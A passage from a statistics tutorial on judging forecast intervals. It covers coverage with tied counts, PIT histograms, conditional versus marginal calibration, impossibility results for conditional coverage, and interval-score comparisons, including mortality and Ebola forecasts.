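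An evaluator who wants the correct forecast to have exactly 90% coverage can count outcomes on the limits partly as hits and partly as misses. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) does this at random in experiments that include abalone ages in whole years. Each interval includes both its limits with some probability and otherwise excludes both. For the hospital, a probability of 51% brings coverage to 90%, but the misses are unequal, with 6.6% of outcomes counted as misses below and 3.4% above.

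Treating the limits separately solves this. If a count of 0 is treated as a miss 37% of the time and a count of 5 is treated as a miss 93% of the time, the miss rate is 5% on each side. Paige (2020), in *Bayesian Multiresolution Modeling Of Georeferenced Data*, objects that with random limits, two statisticians could report different results from the same data. Paige replaces the random choice with fractions, so each count of 0 adds 0.37 to the total number of misses.

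Ties also affect the share of outcomes counted as below a single quantile. The scoringutils documentation defines quantile coverage as the share of outcomes "smaller than" the quantile, but the code in *R/get-coverage.R*, as of April 2025, also includes outcomes equal to it. For the hospital's 5% quantile, the documented definition gives 0% and the code gives 13.5%. Neither is close to 5%, even though the forecast is correct. For count data, it is safer to report both shares and check that the stated level lies between them.

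### The probability integral transform

A forecaster who issues a whole distribution has stated a quantile at every level, and an evaluator can check them all at once with the probability integral transform (PIT). The PIT value of an outcome is the forecast probability of a value at or below it. If $F_t$ is the cumulative distribution function of the forecast in case $t$, which gives that probability for any number, and $y_t$ is the outcome, then

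$$p_t = F_t(y_t).$$

For example, the grid operator's peak of 39.4 gigawatts on the first Thursday was above the 95% quantile, so its PIT value is more than 0.95.

An outcome lies at or below the 5% quantile exactly when its PIT value is at most 0.05, and the same holds at every other level. If the PIT values are uniform, meaning evenly spread between 0 and 1, then 5% of outcomes lie at or below the 5% quantiles and 37% at or below the 37% quantiles. Every quantile is right on average, although individual forecasts can still be wrong. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, call this uniformity probabilistic calibration and point out that it gives nominal coverage to every interval between two quantiles, including lopsided ones. For example, half of the outcomes should fall between the 10% and 60% quantiles.

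Evaluators usually plot the values in a histogram, and Gneiting and colleagues consider 10 or 20 bins generally adequate. With 20 bins, each should hold 5% of the outcomes. The share of outcomes in the middle 18 bins is the coverage of the central 90% interval, and the share in the middle 10 is the coverage of the central 50% interval. Outcomes below the 90% interval are in the leftmost bin, and those above it are in the rightmost. For the biased forecaster in the table, the leftmost bin holds 9% of outcomes and the rightmost 1%, and the bars fall steadily from left to right.

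A slope like this is typical of bias. Gneiting and colleagues add that a U shape often means the forecast distributions are too narrow, while a hump in the middle indicates they are too wide. Some unevenness is due to chance. With 1,000 independent cases, each of the 20 bins should hold 50 outcomes, give or take 14. Bosse and colleagues advise against formal tests of uniformity in most applications because the PIT values of successive forecasts are often correlated.

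When a forecast consists of a few quantiles, the evaluator knows only which two quantiles the outcome fell between, not its exact PIT value. The COVID-19 forecasts in Bosse and colleagues' examples have 23 quantiles, which create 24 bins. Each bin should contain between 1% of outcomes (at the extremes) and 5% (in the middle), so the evaluator has to compare each bin with its own target.

Counts also need an adjustment. The rural hospital's PIT value would be 0.135 on every day without admissions, so the bins below 0.135 would be empty even if the forecasts were correct. Resin and colleagues use a randomised version, which draws a number uniformly between the forecast probability of a count below the observed one and the forecast probability of the observed count or a smaller one. On a day without admissions, the draw is between 0 and 0.135. Correct forecasts then give uniform values. For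 discrete outcomes, uniformity is a stricter requirement than the inequalities for quantiles. Resin and colleagues construct a forecast of an outcome with three possible values that satisfies the inequalities at every level, but whose randomised PIT values are not uniform.

Even when forecasts are unbiased, the histogram can also reveal faults that don't show in the coverage of a single interval. Gneiting and colleagues examined 5,136 forecasts of wind speed two hours ahead at the Stateline wind energy centre in the north-western United States. The 90% intervals of a standard autoregressive model, which predicts from recent wind speeds, covered 90.4% of outcomes, closer to nominal than either competing method's. But its 50% intervals covered 55.6%, about eight standard errors above nominal if the cases were independent, and its histogram had a hump in the middle.

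The model issued normal distributions whose spread did not follow rapid changes in how predictable the wind was. Combining steady and unsettled hours tends to produce many small errors and a few very large ones. If a normal distribution's central 90% interval contains 90% of such errors, its central 50% interval is too wide and contains more than half of them.

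## Coverage on average and calibration in particular circumstances

As with the wind-speed model, coverage can be right overall even when the forecaster ignores changes in how predictable the outcome is. Suppose half of all days are calm and half are volatile, and the outcome follows a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 on calm days and 3 on volatile days. The forecaster does not distinguish between them and issues the same nominal 90% interval, from −3.85 to 3.85, every day.

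On calm days, the limits are 3.85 standard deviations from zero, and the outcome falls outside them about once in 8,500 days. On volatile days, the limits are 1.28 standard deviations from zero, so the interval contains 80% of the outcomes. Overall coverage is 90%, halfway between nearly 100% and 80%.

The misses split evenly between the two sides, so counting outcomes below each limit would not reveal the problem either. But on a volatile day, anyone who relies on the interval faces twice the stated risk of a miss, and would need limits of ±4.93 to reduce that risk to 10%. On a calm day, ±1.645 would be enough, so users who prepare for anything up to 3.85 are wasting effort.

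### Marginal and conditional coverage

Let $X$ stand for the circumstances known when the forecaster issues the interval, such as the season, the expected temperature or, in the example, whether the day is calm. (Statisticians call these covariates.) An interval from $L$ to $U$ with nominal level $1-\alpha$ has correct marginal coverage if

$$P(L \le Y \le U) = 1-\alpha,$$

and correct conditional coverage given $X$ if

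$$P(L \le Y \le U \mid X = x) = 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Marginal coverage is the average of the conditional coverages, weighted by how often each circumstance occurs. Correct conditional coverage therefore implies correct marginal coverage, but not the reverse, because different conditional coverages can have the same average. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who gives each patient a 95% interval for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. If 5% of the patients are under 25, the intervals could miss the actual change for all of them, contain it for everyone else, and still have correct marginal coverage.

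Conformal methods often produce this kind of unevenness. Allen and colleagues point out that many of them produce intervals of fixed length, which cannot adapt to how hard each case is to predict. In the example with calm and volatile days, split conformal prediction with absolute errors around zero would give an interval of about ±3.85.

### Weekly deaths by season

In *Empirical prediction intervals applied to short term mortality forecasts and excess deaths* (*Population Health Metrics*), Duerst and Schöley (2024) found a similar pattern in real forecasts. Researchers estimate excess deaths by comparing the number of deaths in a week with the number forecast for normal conditions. If the actual number is above the forecast's 95% interval, they may conclude that something unusual has happened.

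The conventional model in the study takes its intervals from a negative binomial distribution, which is commonly used for counts that vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. The model follows the seasonal rise and fall in expected deaths, but assumes that the relative size of the forecast errors is about the same all year. Duerst and Schöley compared it with two methods that use the errors of earlier forecasts. One fits a skewed version of the normal distribution to those errors, with a spread and skewness that depend on the week of the year. The other uses the quantiles of those errors directly. The table gives the coverage of the 95% intervals for 23 European countries in test periods from 2016 to 2018.

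| Source of the 95% interval | Whole year | Dec–Feb | Mar–May | Jun–Aug | Sep–Nov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial model | 93% | 85% | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| Past errors, smooth distribution | 91% | 89% | 89% | 91% | 94% |
| Past errors, direct quantiles | 86% | 86% | 82% | 86% | 91% |

Over the whole year, the conventional intervals had coverage closest to 95%. But they missed 15% of outcomes in winter, three times the stated rate, and only 1% in autumn. Winter deaths depend heavily on the severity of the influenza season, which is hard to predict, so winter intervals need to be wider. The smooth distribution allows for this, and its coverage varied less over the year. Its coverage was still below 95% in every season, and in spring and summer the conventional intervals were closer to 95%. The test periods contained only a few winters, so there were far fewer independent cases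 than country-weeks.

An analyst who relied on the 93% annual coverage would treat too many ordinary winter weeks as abnormal. In the winter of 2022–23, journalists asked Duerst and Schöley about estimates that deaths in Germany were about 10% above the expected number. An excess of 8% to 12% would fall outside the conventional 95% intervals in most countries at any time of year, but it might have to reach 16%, or more in small populations, to fall outside the seasonal ones. For France, the estimated chance of an excess of at least 10% in a normal week was close to zero in spring but reached 20% in winter.

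### Calibration given the forecast

Instead of grouping cases by season, an evaluator can group them by the forecast itself. The table lists four properties of a central interval in order of increasing strength, assuming a continuous outcome. (With ties, inequalities like those in the previous section replace the equations.)

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Correct marginal coverage | $P(L \le Y \le U) = 1-\alpha$ |
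| Unconditional calibration | $P(Y<L) = P(Y>U) = \alpha/2$ |
| Quantile calibration | $P(Y<L \mid L) = \alpha/2$ and $P(Y>U \mid U) = \alpha/2$ |
| Auto-calibration | $P(Y<L \mid L,U) = P(Y>U \mid L,U) = \alpha/2$ |

For the grid operator's 90% intervals, quantile calibration requires that peaks exceed 38 gigawatts on 5% of the days when the upper limit, the 95% quantile, is 38. The same must hold for every other upper limit, and peaks must fall below each lower limit on 5% of the days it is forecast. Auto-calibration requires that peaks fall below the lower limit on 5% of days and above the upper limit on 5% of days among all days with the same pair of limits, such as 31 and 38 gigawatts. Since the limits determine the width, auto-calibration also ensures 90% coverage among intervals of the same width.

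Each property implies those above it. If 5% of outcomes fall above the upper limit for every pair of limits, then 5% also do so across all pairs with the same upper limit, and across all days. Gneiting and Resin prove that auto-calibration implies quantile calibration, which in turn implies unconditional calibration, and Resin and colleagues extend the hierarchy to other properties. Allen and colleagues describe the corresponding relations for intervals. They also use an intermediate property called isotonic calibration, which is weaker than auto-calibration but easier to check with data.

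None of these implications holds in reverse. The previous section showed that marginal coverage can be correct when both quantiles are wrong. Unconditional calibration can also hold without quantile calibration. For example, the operator might issue 95% quantiles of 38 and 40 gigawatts equally often, and peaks might exceed them 9% and 1% of the time, respectively. The average exceedance rate is the correct 5%, but the rate is too high for the 38-gigawatt quantile and too low for the 40-gigawatt quantile.

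A forecast can also be quantile calibrated but not auto-calibrated. Suppose the operator uses lower limits of 27 and 31 gigawatts and upper limits of 38 and 40, with all four combinations equally common. The miss rate below is always 5%, but the rate above depends on the combination:

| | Upper limit 38 | Upper limit 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit 27 | 8% | 2% |
| Lower limit 31 | 2% | 8% |

Peaks exceed each upper limit 5% of the time, so both limits are quantile calibrated. But the coverage of a given interval is either 87% or 93%.

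For a full forecast distribution $F$, auto-calibration requires that

$$P(Y \le y \mid F) = F(y) \quad \text{for every } y.$$

Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating density forecasts*, named this property auto-calibration and distinguished it from calibration with respect to an information set, meaning everything the forecaster could have used. A forecast calibrated with respect to the information set is also auto-calibrated, but an auto-calibrated forecast may ignore useful information. Any constant interval with 5% of outcomes on each side is auto-calibrated, including the interval of ±3.85, which covers only 80% of outcomes on volatile days. Someone can therefore rely on this interval if they know only the forecast, but not if they also know that the day is volatile.

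Despite its name, "marginal calibration" does not mean correct marginal coverage. Gneiting and colleagues use the term when the average of the forecast distributions matches the overall distribution of the outcomes:

$$E[F(y)] = P(Y \le y) \quad \text{for every } y.$$

If the operator's forecasts give an average probability of 12% to peaks above 38 gigawatts, for example, peaks should exceed that level on 12% of days. Resin and colleagues show how a forecast can have this property but fail a check of its quantiles. Their forecaster draws several values at random from the outcome's true distribution and issues them as the forecast, much as weather centres issue sets of simulations. On average, these sets match the true distribution. But with ten draws, the 5% and 95% quantiles are the lowest and highest values drawn. When the outcome is ranked together with the ten draws, it is equally likely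 to have any of the eleven ranks. It therefore falls outside the interval two times in eleven, and the nominal 90% interval has only 82% coverage.

### Four simulated forecasters

Gneiting and colleagues ran a simulation in which four very different forecasters had nearly the same coverage. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew a number $\mu$ from a standard normal distribution and then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. In weather forecasting, $\mu$ would represent everything a forecaster could know about the current state of the atmosphere. The forecasters use it in different ways:

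- The ideal forecaster issues the true distribution, with mean $\mu$ and variance 1.
- The climatological forecaster ignores $\mu$ and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2.
- The unfocused forecaster issues an equal mixture of the true distribution and a copy of it shifted by 1, with a coin toss deciding whether the shift is up or down.
- Hamill's forecaster passes each task at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are too high by 0.5, another's are too low by 0.5, and the third's have the right mean but a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1.

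| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width, 50% | Average width, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 1.35 | 3.29 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 1.91 | 4.65 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 1.52 | 3.68 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 1.49 | 3.62 |

The standard errors of coverage are 0.5 percentage points at the 50% level and 0.3 at the 90% level, so chance can explain much of the variation. At the 50% level, the unfocused forecaster and Hamill's forecaster came closer to nominal coverage than the ideal forecaster did. The PIT histograms were also nearly flat for all four forecasters.

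The climatological forecaster is auto-calibrated for the same reason as the forecaster who always issues ±3.85. The climatological 90% interval is always ±2.33, and it contains 98% of outcomes when $\mu$ is 0 but only 63% when $\mu$ is 2.

Hamill's forecaster makes two kinds of error that offset each other. The two biased students' 90% intervals cover 86% of outcomes, and the third student's wider intervals cover 97%, which gives an average of 89.5%. Grouping the cases by interval width would reveal both errors, because only the third student issues the wider intervals. The errors do not cancel exactly, but Gneiting and colleagues calculate that the share of outcomes below any quantile differs from the stated level by at most about 0.3 percentage points.

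The unfocused forecaster's errors cancel exactly. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $z$, and measure all distances from $\mu$. When the shift is upward, the quantile at level $p$ is the number $x$ for which

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Phi(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Phi(x-1) = p.$$

When the shift is downward, the whole forecast distribution is 1 lower, so the quantile is $x-1$. The outcome has a standard normal distribution around $\mu$ in both cases. The share of outcomes below the quantile is therefore $\Phi(x)$ after an upward shift and $\Phi(x-1)$ after a downward one, and by the equation these average to $p$. Every quantile is right on average, although none is right in either half of the cases.

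For the 95% quantile, $x$ is about 2.34. After an upward shift, outcomes exceed this limit 1% of the time, and after a downward shift, they exceed the limit of 1.34 about 9% of the time. The 5% quantile has the opposite errors:

| Shift | 90% interval, measured from $\mu$ | Misses below | Misses above | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | −1.34 to 2.34 | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| Down | −2.34 to 1.34 | 1% | 9% | 90% |

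The intervals therefore have 90% coverage for every value of $\mu$ and both directions of the shift. Coverage can thus be correct conditional on everything that affects the forecast even when the quantiles are wrong. Counting misses on each side separately exposed the lopsided interval in the previous section, but it does not help here, because the side with the excess misses changes at random and the overall miss rate is 5% on each side.

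An evaluator who sees only the forecasts and outcomes can still detect the fault by checking quantile calibration. Because $\mu$ is usually close to zero, forecasts centred far above zero are more likely to have an upward shift, and those centred far below zero are more likely to have a downward one. When the forecast distribution is centred on 2, the shift is upward about 88% of the time, and outcomes exceed the 95% quantile in only 1.9% of cases. When it is centred on −2, outcomes exceed that quantile in 8.1% of cases.

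Gneiting and Resin describe a check that would wrongly reject even the ideal forecaster. It groups forecasts by the width of their central 50% intervals and compares that width with the range spanned by the middle half of the outcomes. The ideal forecaster's intervals all have a width of 1.35, but the middle half of the outcomes spans 1.91 because the centre of the distribution moves from round to round. An evaluator who groups forecasts by width should therefore compare coverage with the nominal level instead.

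### Why no method can guarantee conditional coverage

Split conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage for any distribution if the cases are exchangeable. No useful method can do the same for conditional coverage when circumstances vary continuously, as temperature does. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, and Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved versions of this result. In Vovk's version, if a method guarantees at least 90% conditional coverage for every distribution, its prediction set at almost any exact temperature must have infinite length at least 90% of the time.

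This is because a finite amount of data cannot rule out strange behaviour in a very small range of circumstances. Suppose the grid operator has data for 1,000 days and expects a temperature of 3.17 degrees tomorrow. Take any ordinary joint distribution of temperature and demand, and alter it only in a band around 3.17 degrees so narrow that a day has a one-in-a-million chance of falling in it. Within the band, let demand be equally likely to take any value in a range of a million gigawatts.

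There is a 99.9% chance that none of the 1,000 days fell in the band, in which case the data can't be used to tell the two distributions apart. The method must therefore issue nearly the same intervals under both. But the guarantee also applies to the altered distribution, where an interval of ordinary length would almost never contain the outcome. To reach 90% coverage in the band, the method can issue such intervals at most about 10% of the time. The same argument holds for arbitrarily narrow bands and arbitrarily wide ranges, so the remaining intervals must be infinitely long, even if demand actually follows the original distribution.

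Barber and colleagues describe a useless method that meets the requirement. It ignores the data and issues the whole number line with probability 90% and an empty set otherwise. Knowing the possible outcomes in advance, such as the limits on real demand, does not help much. Vovk proves that if a method guarantees 90% conditional coverage for a choice among ten labels, its prediction sets must contain at least nine of them on average.

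The result does not apply to circumstances that recur exactly, such as the day of the week, because the forecaster can use past cases of the same kind. It also does not apply if the forecaster assumes a model. For example, if demand depends linearly on temperature and the errors are normal with constant variance, days at 1 and 6 degrees provide information about days at 3.17. A good model can therefore still have nearly correct conditional coverage in practice, but a guarantee requires assumptions about the distribution.

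Ignoring small groups does not solve the problem. Barber and colleagues consider a guarantee of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, however the group is defined. Intervals with 99.5% marginal coverage would achieve this, because they miss only 0.5% of all outcomes, and even if all the misses occur in one such group, its miss rate is at most 5%. They prove that no method can do essentially better than this crude solution. For a normal distribution, these intervals are about 43% wider than ordinary 95% intervals. The difficulty comes from requiring coverage in every possible group, including irregular collections of patients who have nothing in common except that they are hard to predict.

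Forecasters can guarantee coverage for groups they choose in advance. Vovk gives the example of a predictor with a stated error rate of 5% that errs for 10% of men and 0% of women, and notes that both groups could object to the stated figure. The remedy is to calibrate within each category, comparing a new case only with past cases of the same kind. With enough calibration cases in each category, this would replace the constant ±3.85 with about ±1.645 on calm days and ±4.93 on volatile ones.

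The groups can also overlap, as when a patient belongs to one group of people of similar age and another of people with similar symptoms. Barber and colleagues' method calculates a margin of error for each sufficiently large group and gives each new case the widest margin of any group it belongs to. The intervals can be reasonably narrow if the collection of groups is simple enough relative to the amount of data.

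Lei and Wasserman instead divide the range of a continuous variable such as temperature into small cells. Their method guarantees coverage within each cell for a finite sample. If the distribution of demand changes smoothly with temperature, conditional coverage also approaches the nominal level as the data accumulate and the cells shrink. The smoothness assumption rules out sudden changes like the one at 3.17 degrees.

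*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists a further approach, which replaces groups with weights. For a function $h$ of the circumstances, it requires that

$$E\big[h(X)\,\big(\mathbf{1}\{L \le Y \le U\} - (1-\alpha)\big)\big] = 0.$$

If $h$ is 1 in winter and 0 otherwise, the equation means that coverage is correct in winter. If $h(X)$ is the temperature and marginal coverage is correct, it means that hits are uncorrelated with temperature. Requiring the equation to hold for every function $h$ would be the same as requiring full conditional coverage, so a practical method has to restrict the functions it considers.

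*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for inference about the conditional mean and median, so forecasters cannot avoid the problem by seeking a guarantee for either of those instead.

### Which circumstances to condition on

A more basic objection to demanding calibration in all circumstances is that conditional coverage has no single value, because it depends on which circumstances the evaluator takes into account. If these include the outcome itself, every interval has coverage of either 0% or 100%, and no uncertain forecast could pass. A reasonable standard must therefore exclude some information.

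Tsyplakov's definition implies that an evaluator should condition only on information available when the forecaster issued the forecast. In the example with calm and volatile days, suppose the forecaster has a signal that correctly identifies the kind of day 80% of the time. The correct 90% interval is ±2.37 when the signal indicates a calm day and ±4.60 when it indicates a volatile one. Both intervals have 90% coverage given the signal. But if an evaluator later sorts the days by what they turned out to be, coverage is 99% on calm days and 81% on volatile ones. Coverage on volatile days is barely better than with the constant interval, even though the forecaster used the signal perfectly.

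By this rule, the low winter coverage of the mortality intervals was a fault, because forecasters know in advance when winter will come. Low coverage in weeks that turned out to have severe influenza would not by itself have been a fault, because the severity might have been impossible to foresee.

Gneiting and Resin prefer to exclude outside circumstances from the definition of calibration. They follow the statistician Philip Dawid's principle that evaluators should judge forecasts only against the outcomes, without considering how the forecaster produced them. The strictest standard of this kind is auto-calibration. It avoids arguments about which circumstances to include, but it is easier to meet for forecasters who give less information, such as those who issue the same interval every day.

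Auto-calibration is thus too lenient for users who know more than the forecast tells them. A hospital manager who plans for winter needs to know winter coverage, whether or not the forecaster's intervals depend on the season. Evaluators can help these users by choosing the relevant circumstances before they look at the results. Allen and colleagues mention periods of time, regions and interval length as common choices. The list must be short, because each division leaves fewer cases per group. If the grid operator divides 1,000 days by season and day of the week, the 28 groups have about 36 days each, and the standard error of 90% coverage in each group is about 5 percentage points even if the days are independent.

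No such list can rule out every fault. Tsyplakov constructs a series in which each value almost determines the next, but through a formula so sensitive that tiny differences one day lead to completely different expectations the next. The values have a standard normal distribution overall, and ordinary tests of the PIT values detect no dependence. A forecaster who issues ±1.645 every day has 90% coverage overall, and would have close to 90% after high values and after low ones. But if the remaining random error has a standard deviation of only 0.01, someone who knew the formula could tell in advance, with very few exceptions, which days would be misses.

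## Interval width and what coverage says without it

Someone who knew the formula behind Tsyplakov's series could issue 90% intervals of about ±0.016 around each day's expected value, assuming the small remaining error is normal. These are a hundred times narrower than the constant ±1.645 intervals, but both sets contain 90% of the outcomes, so coverage doesn't show that the narrower set is more useful.

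Forecasts with the same coverage can differ in sharpness, which Gneiting and colleagues define as the concentration of the forecast distributions. For intervals, the usual measure is average width. Unlike calibration, sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so an evaluator can compute it before observing any outcomes.

Sharpness alone does not make a forecast good, because anyone can issue a narrow interval. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend maximising sharpness subject to calibration. They conjecture, in deliberately loose terms, that a forecaster who achieved this would be the ideal forecaster, who issues the true distribution every time. A weaker version of the conjecture is that any sufficiently calibrated forecaster's distributions are at least as spread out as the ideal forecaster's. Uniform PIT values are not sufficient calibration for even the weaker version to hold, so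 correct coverage of one interval is not sufficient either.

### Two reasons for a wide interval

Suppose the outcome is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance 1, as in the simulation with four forecasters. A forecaster who knows $\mu$ but issues $\mu \pm 3.29$ as a 90% interval overstates the uncertainty. The interval is twice as wide as it should be and covers 99.9% of outcomes. Counting hits reveals this miscalibration, and halving the width corrects it.

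The climatological forecaster's ±2.33 is also wider than the ideal ±1.645, but it covers 90% of outcomes and is the correct interval for someone who doesn't know $\mu$. Narrowing it to ±1.645 would reduce coverage to about 76%. The forecaster can improve only by learning something about $\mu$.

Excess coverage is a sign of overstated uncertainty, though bias in the forecasts can hide it. Coverage does not show whether a forecaster has left information unused. An evaluator can detect that only by comparing the forecasts with those of a competitor who uses more information, and even the best competitor may have overlooked something.

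### Choosing the narrowest

Researchers often compare methods by discarding those with the wrong coverage and preferring the one with the narrowest intervals among the rest. This rule correctly ranks the ideal forecaster above the climatological one. But *CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, 2025) shows that a forecaster who knows the true distribution can do better under this rule by reporting a different one.

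In one example, half of the cases belong to group 1, where the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The rest belong to group 2, where it is equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and 2. The forecaster has to issue 50% intervals.

| | True central interval | Width | Coverage | Alternative | Width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 1 | 50% | −1 to 1 | 2 | 100% |
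| Group 2 | −1 to 1 | 2 | 50% | 127 to 127 | 0 | 0% |
| Average | | 1.5 | 50% | | 1 | 50% |

The alternative has the right coverage and is a third narrower on average, though its interval for group 2 is a single value that cannot occur. It also gives the wider interval to the more predictable group. It achieves this because each unit of width adds 50 percentage points of coverage in group 1, against 25 in group 2. A forecaster who wants only to reach the target with the least total width will widen intervals where width adds more coverage and narrow them where it adds less.

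At the 90% level, the gain in these two groups is small. Intervals of ±1 and ±1.6 cover 100% and 80% of outcomes and have an average width of 2.6, against 2.7 for the true intervals. The gain is larger if a few cases are very hard to predict. Azizi and colleagues give an example with normal outcomes in which the standard deviation is 1 or 2 in most cases but 11 in one case out of nineteen. The narrowest intervals with 90% coverage overall never contain the outcome in the hard cases, and their average width is 5.49, against 6.58 for the true intervals.

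The average width also doesn't show how widths vary between cases. In the earlier example with calm and volatile days, the correct intervals are 3.29 wide on calm days and 9.87 wide on volatile ones. The average is 6.58, a width the forecaster never issues. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) supplements the average with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the widths divided by their mean. It is 0.5 for these intervals and zero for intervals of constant width. But variation is only useful if it tracks the actual uncertainty. Levi and colleagues' forecaster would have a coefficient of about 0.76 even though its widths are random.

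### The interval score and the pinball loss

The usual remedy is to charge for width and misses together. For an interval from $\ell$ to $u$ with nominal level $1-\alpha$ and an outcome $y$, the interval score, or Winkler score, is

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha = (u-\ell) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(\ell-y)\,\mathbf{1}\{y<\ell\} + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}\{y>u\}.$$

The interval score is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better. At the 90% level, the penalty is 20 times the distance between the outcome and the nearer end of the interval. The grid operator's ten daily intervals had an average width of 6.6 gigawatts, and one of them missed the outcome by 0.9 gigawatts. That miss added 18 to the day's score, so the average score over the ten days was 8.4. A miss of 20 gigawatts would have raised the average to 46.6, but coverage would still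 have been 90%.

The score is a sum of two losses, one for each quantile. For a forecast $q$ of the quantile at level $\tau$, the quantile loss, or pinball loss, is

$$\mathrm{QL}_\tau(q,y) = \begin{cases}(1-\tau)(q-y) & \text{if } y \le q,\\ \tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y>q.\end{cases}$$

For a 95% quantile, each gigawatt by which the forecast is too low costs 0.95, and each gigawatt by which it is too high costs 0.05. Adding the losses of the two limits and multiplying by $2/\alpha$ gives the interval score:

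$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha = \frac{2}{\alpha}\Big[\mathrm{QL}_{\alpha/2}(\ell,y)+\mathrm{QL}_{1-\alpha/2}(u,y)\Big].$$

To see why the true quantiles minimise the expected score, consider raising the upper limit of a 90% interval by a tiny amount. This adds that amount to the width for certain. It also saves 20 times the amount whenever the outcome lies above the limit. The change pays for itself as long as the chance of an outcome above the limit is more than one in twenty, and it stops paying when the chance reaches 5%, which is where the 95% quantile lies. The same reasoning, applied to the pinball loss at any level, shows that raising $q$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ changes the expected loss by about

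$$\varepsilon\,\big[(1-\tau)P(Y\le q) - \tau P(Y>q)\big] = \varepsilon\,\big[P(Y\le q)-\tau\big].$$

As the forecast increases, the expected quantile loss falls until the outcome has probability $\tau$ of lying at or below the forecast, and then it rises. A score is proper when forecasters get the best expected result by stating what they believe, and the interval score is proper for central intervals.

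For a standard normal outcome and a nominal level of 90%, the expected scores are as follows.

| Interval | Coverage | Width | Expected penalty for misses | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half width, ±0.82 | 58.9% | 1.64 | 4.62 | 6.27 |
| Correct, ±1.645 | 90% | 3.29 | 0.84 | 4.13 |
| Double width, ±3.29 | 99.9% | 6.58 | 0.005 | 6.58 |

Halving the interval width worsens the expected score slightly less than doubling it does, even though the 58.9% coverage from halving looks much worse than the 99.9% from doubling. The climatological forecaster's expected score is 5.83, which is better than the score of either miscalibrated forecaster, although both of them know the mean.

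The argument about raising a limit also holds within each set of circumstances the forecaster can distinguish, so the conditional quantiles give the lowest expected score. In the example with two groups, the true 50% intervals have an expected score of 2.25. The alternative scores 255, mostly because 127 is far from any possible outcome. If the forecaster issued the single value 0 in group 2 instead, the score would be 3, which is still worse than 2.25.

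It is not obvious how often the narrowest-interval rule goes wrong in practice. Azizi and colleagues found that width and quantile loss generally favoured the same method on 17 real datasets, perhaps because none of the methods was designed to exploit the rule. They report their own method's gains partly as reductions in width. But Allen and colleagues found disagreements between two neural-network methods that forecast quantiles, one with a conformal adjustment and one without:

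| Data | Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook comments | Adjusted | 90% | 1.11 | 6.17 |
| Facebook comments | Unadjusted | 89% | 1.57 | 4.34 |
| Bicycle rentals | Adjusted | 90% | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Bicycle rentals | Unadjusted | 90% | 0.59 | 0.79 |

For the Facebook data, the adjusted intervals were much narrower, but outcomes that fell outside them missed by about twice as much on average. For the bicycle data, coverage and average width were the same to two decimal places, so only the score distinguished the methods. Allen and colleagues conclude that shorter intervals indicate better forecasts if the forecasts are auto-calibrated, but not if they are only calibrated on average. With normal outcomes, for example, the expected score of an auto-calibrated 90% interval is always about 1.25 times its width, so width and expected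 score give the same ranking.

Unlike coverage, the interval score has no target value, so evaluators can only use it to compare forecasts of the same outcomes. They also cannot tell from a bad score alone whether the forecaster should correct the widths or look for more information, but they can decompose the average score to separate the two.

### Ebola forecasts in 2019

Roosa, Tariq and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-model forecasts of the ongoing Ebola epidemic*, used all of these measures when they forecast weekly cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They compared seven models between March and September 2019. The table shows the results for forecasts up to four weeks ahead in the first phase, when cases were rising. (The seventh model, which switches between the others, was identical to the logistic model in this phase.)

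| Model | Coverage of 95% intervals | Interval score | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double logistic | 100% | 207.3 | 8,308.6 |
| Endemic Richards | 81.3% | 247.9 | 580.0 |
| Richards | 81.3% | 428.5 | 2,072.1 |
| Logistic | 68.8% | 553.5 | 1,857.5 |
| Sub-epidemic II | 56.3% | 646.1 | 4,050.6 |
| Sub-epidemic I | 56.3% | 672.3 | 3,987.3 |

The double logistic model, which allows for two peaks, had perfect coverage but the largest squared error. Its root mean squared error was about 91 cases a week, against 24 for the endemic Richards model, which allows cases to settle at a steady level. Roosa and colleagues attribute the coverage to very wide intervals. Every outcome fell inside its interval, so the interval score of 207.3 is the average width.

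That was still the best interval score of any model. At the 95% level, the score rises by 40 for each case by which an outcome falls outside the interval, so the other models' misses added more to their scores than their narrower intervals took off. Squared error depends only on the best guess and the interval score only on the limits, so a model can come last on one and first on the other.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the double logistic model's averages cover only two of the phase's four weekly reports, or eight outcomes. If those outcomes were independent, calibrated 95% intervals would contain all eight about two times in three, so perfect coverage does not prove that the intervals were too wide for their level. The model had at most eight weeks of data to fit its six parameters, so its wide intervals may have fairly reflected how little it could extract from them.

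Roosa and colleagues also used coverage of the fitted data to decide when to switch from a simple model to a more complex one. They warn that this could fail badly with other models, since an interval from zero to infinity would always be chosen, and suggest using the interval score instead.

### Coverage-width indices

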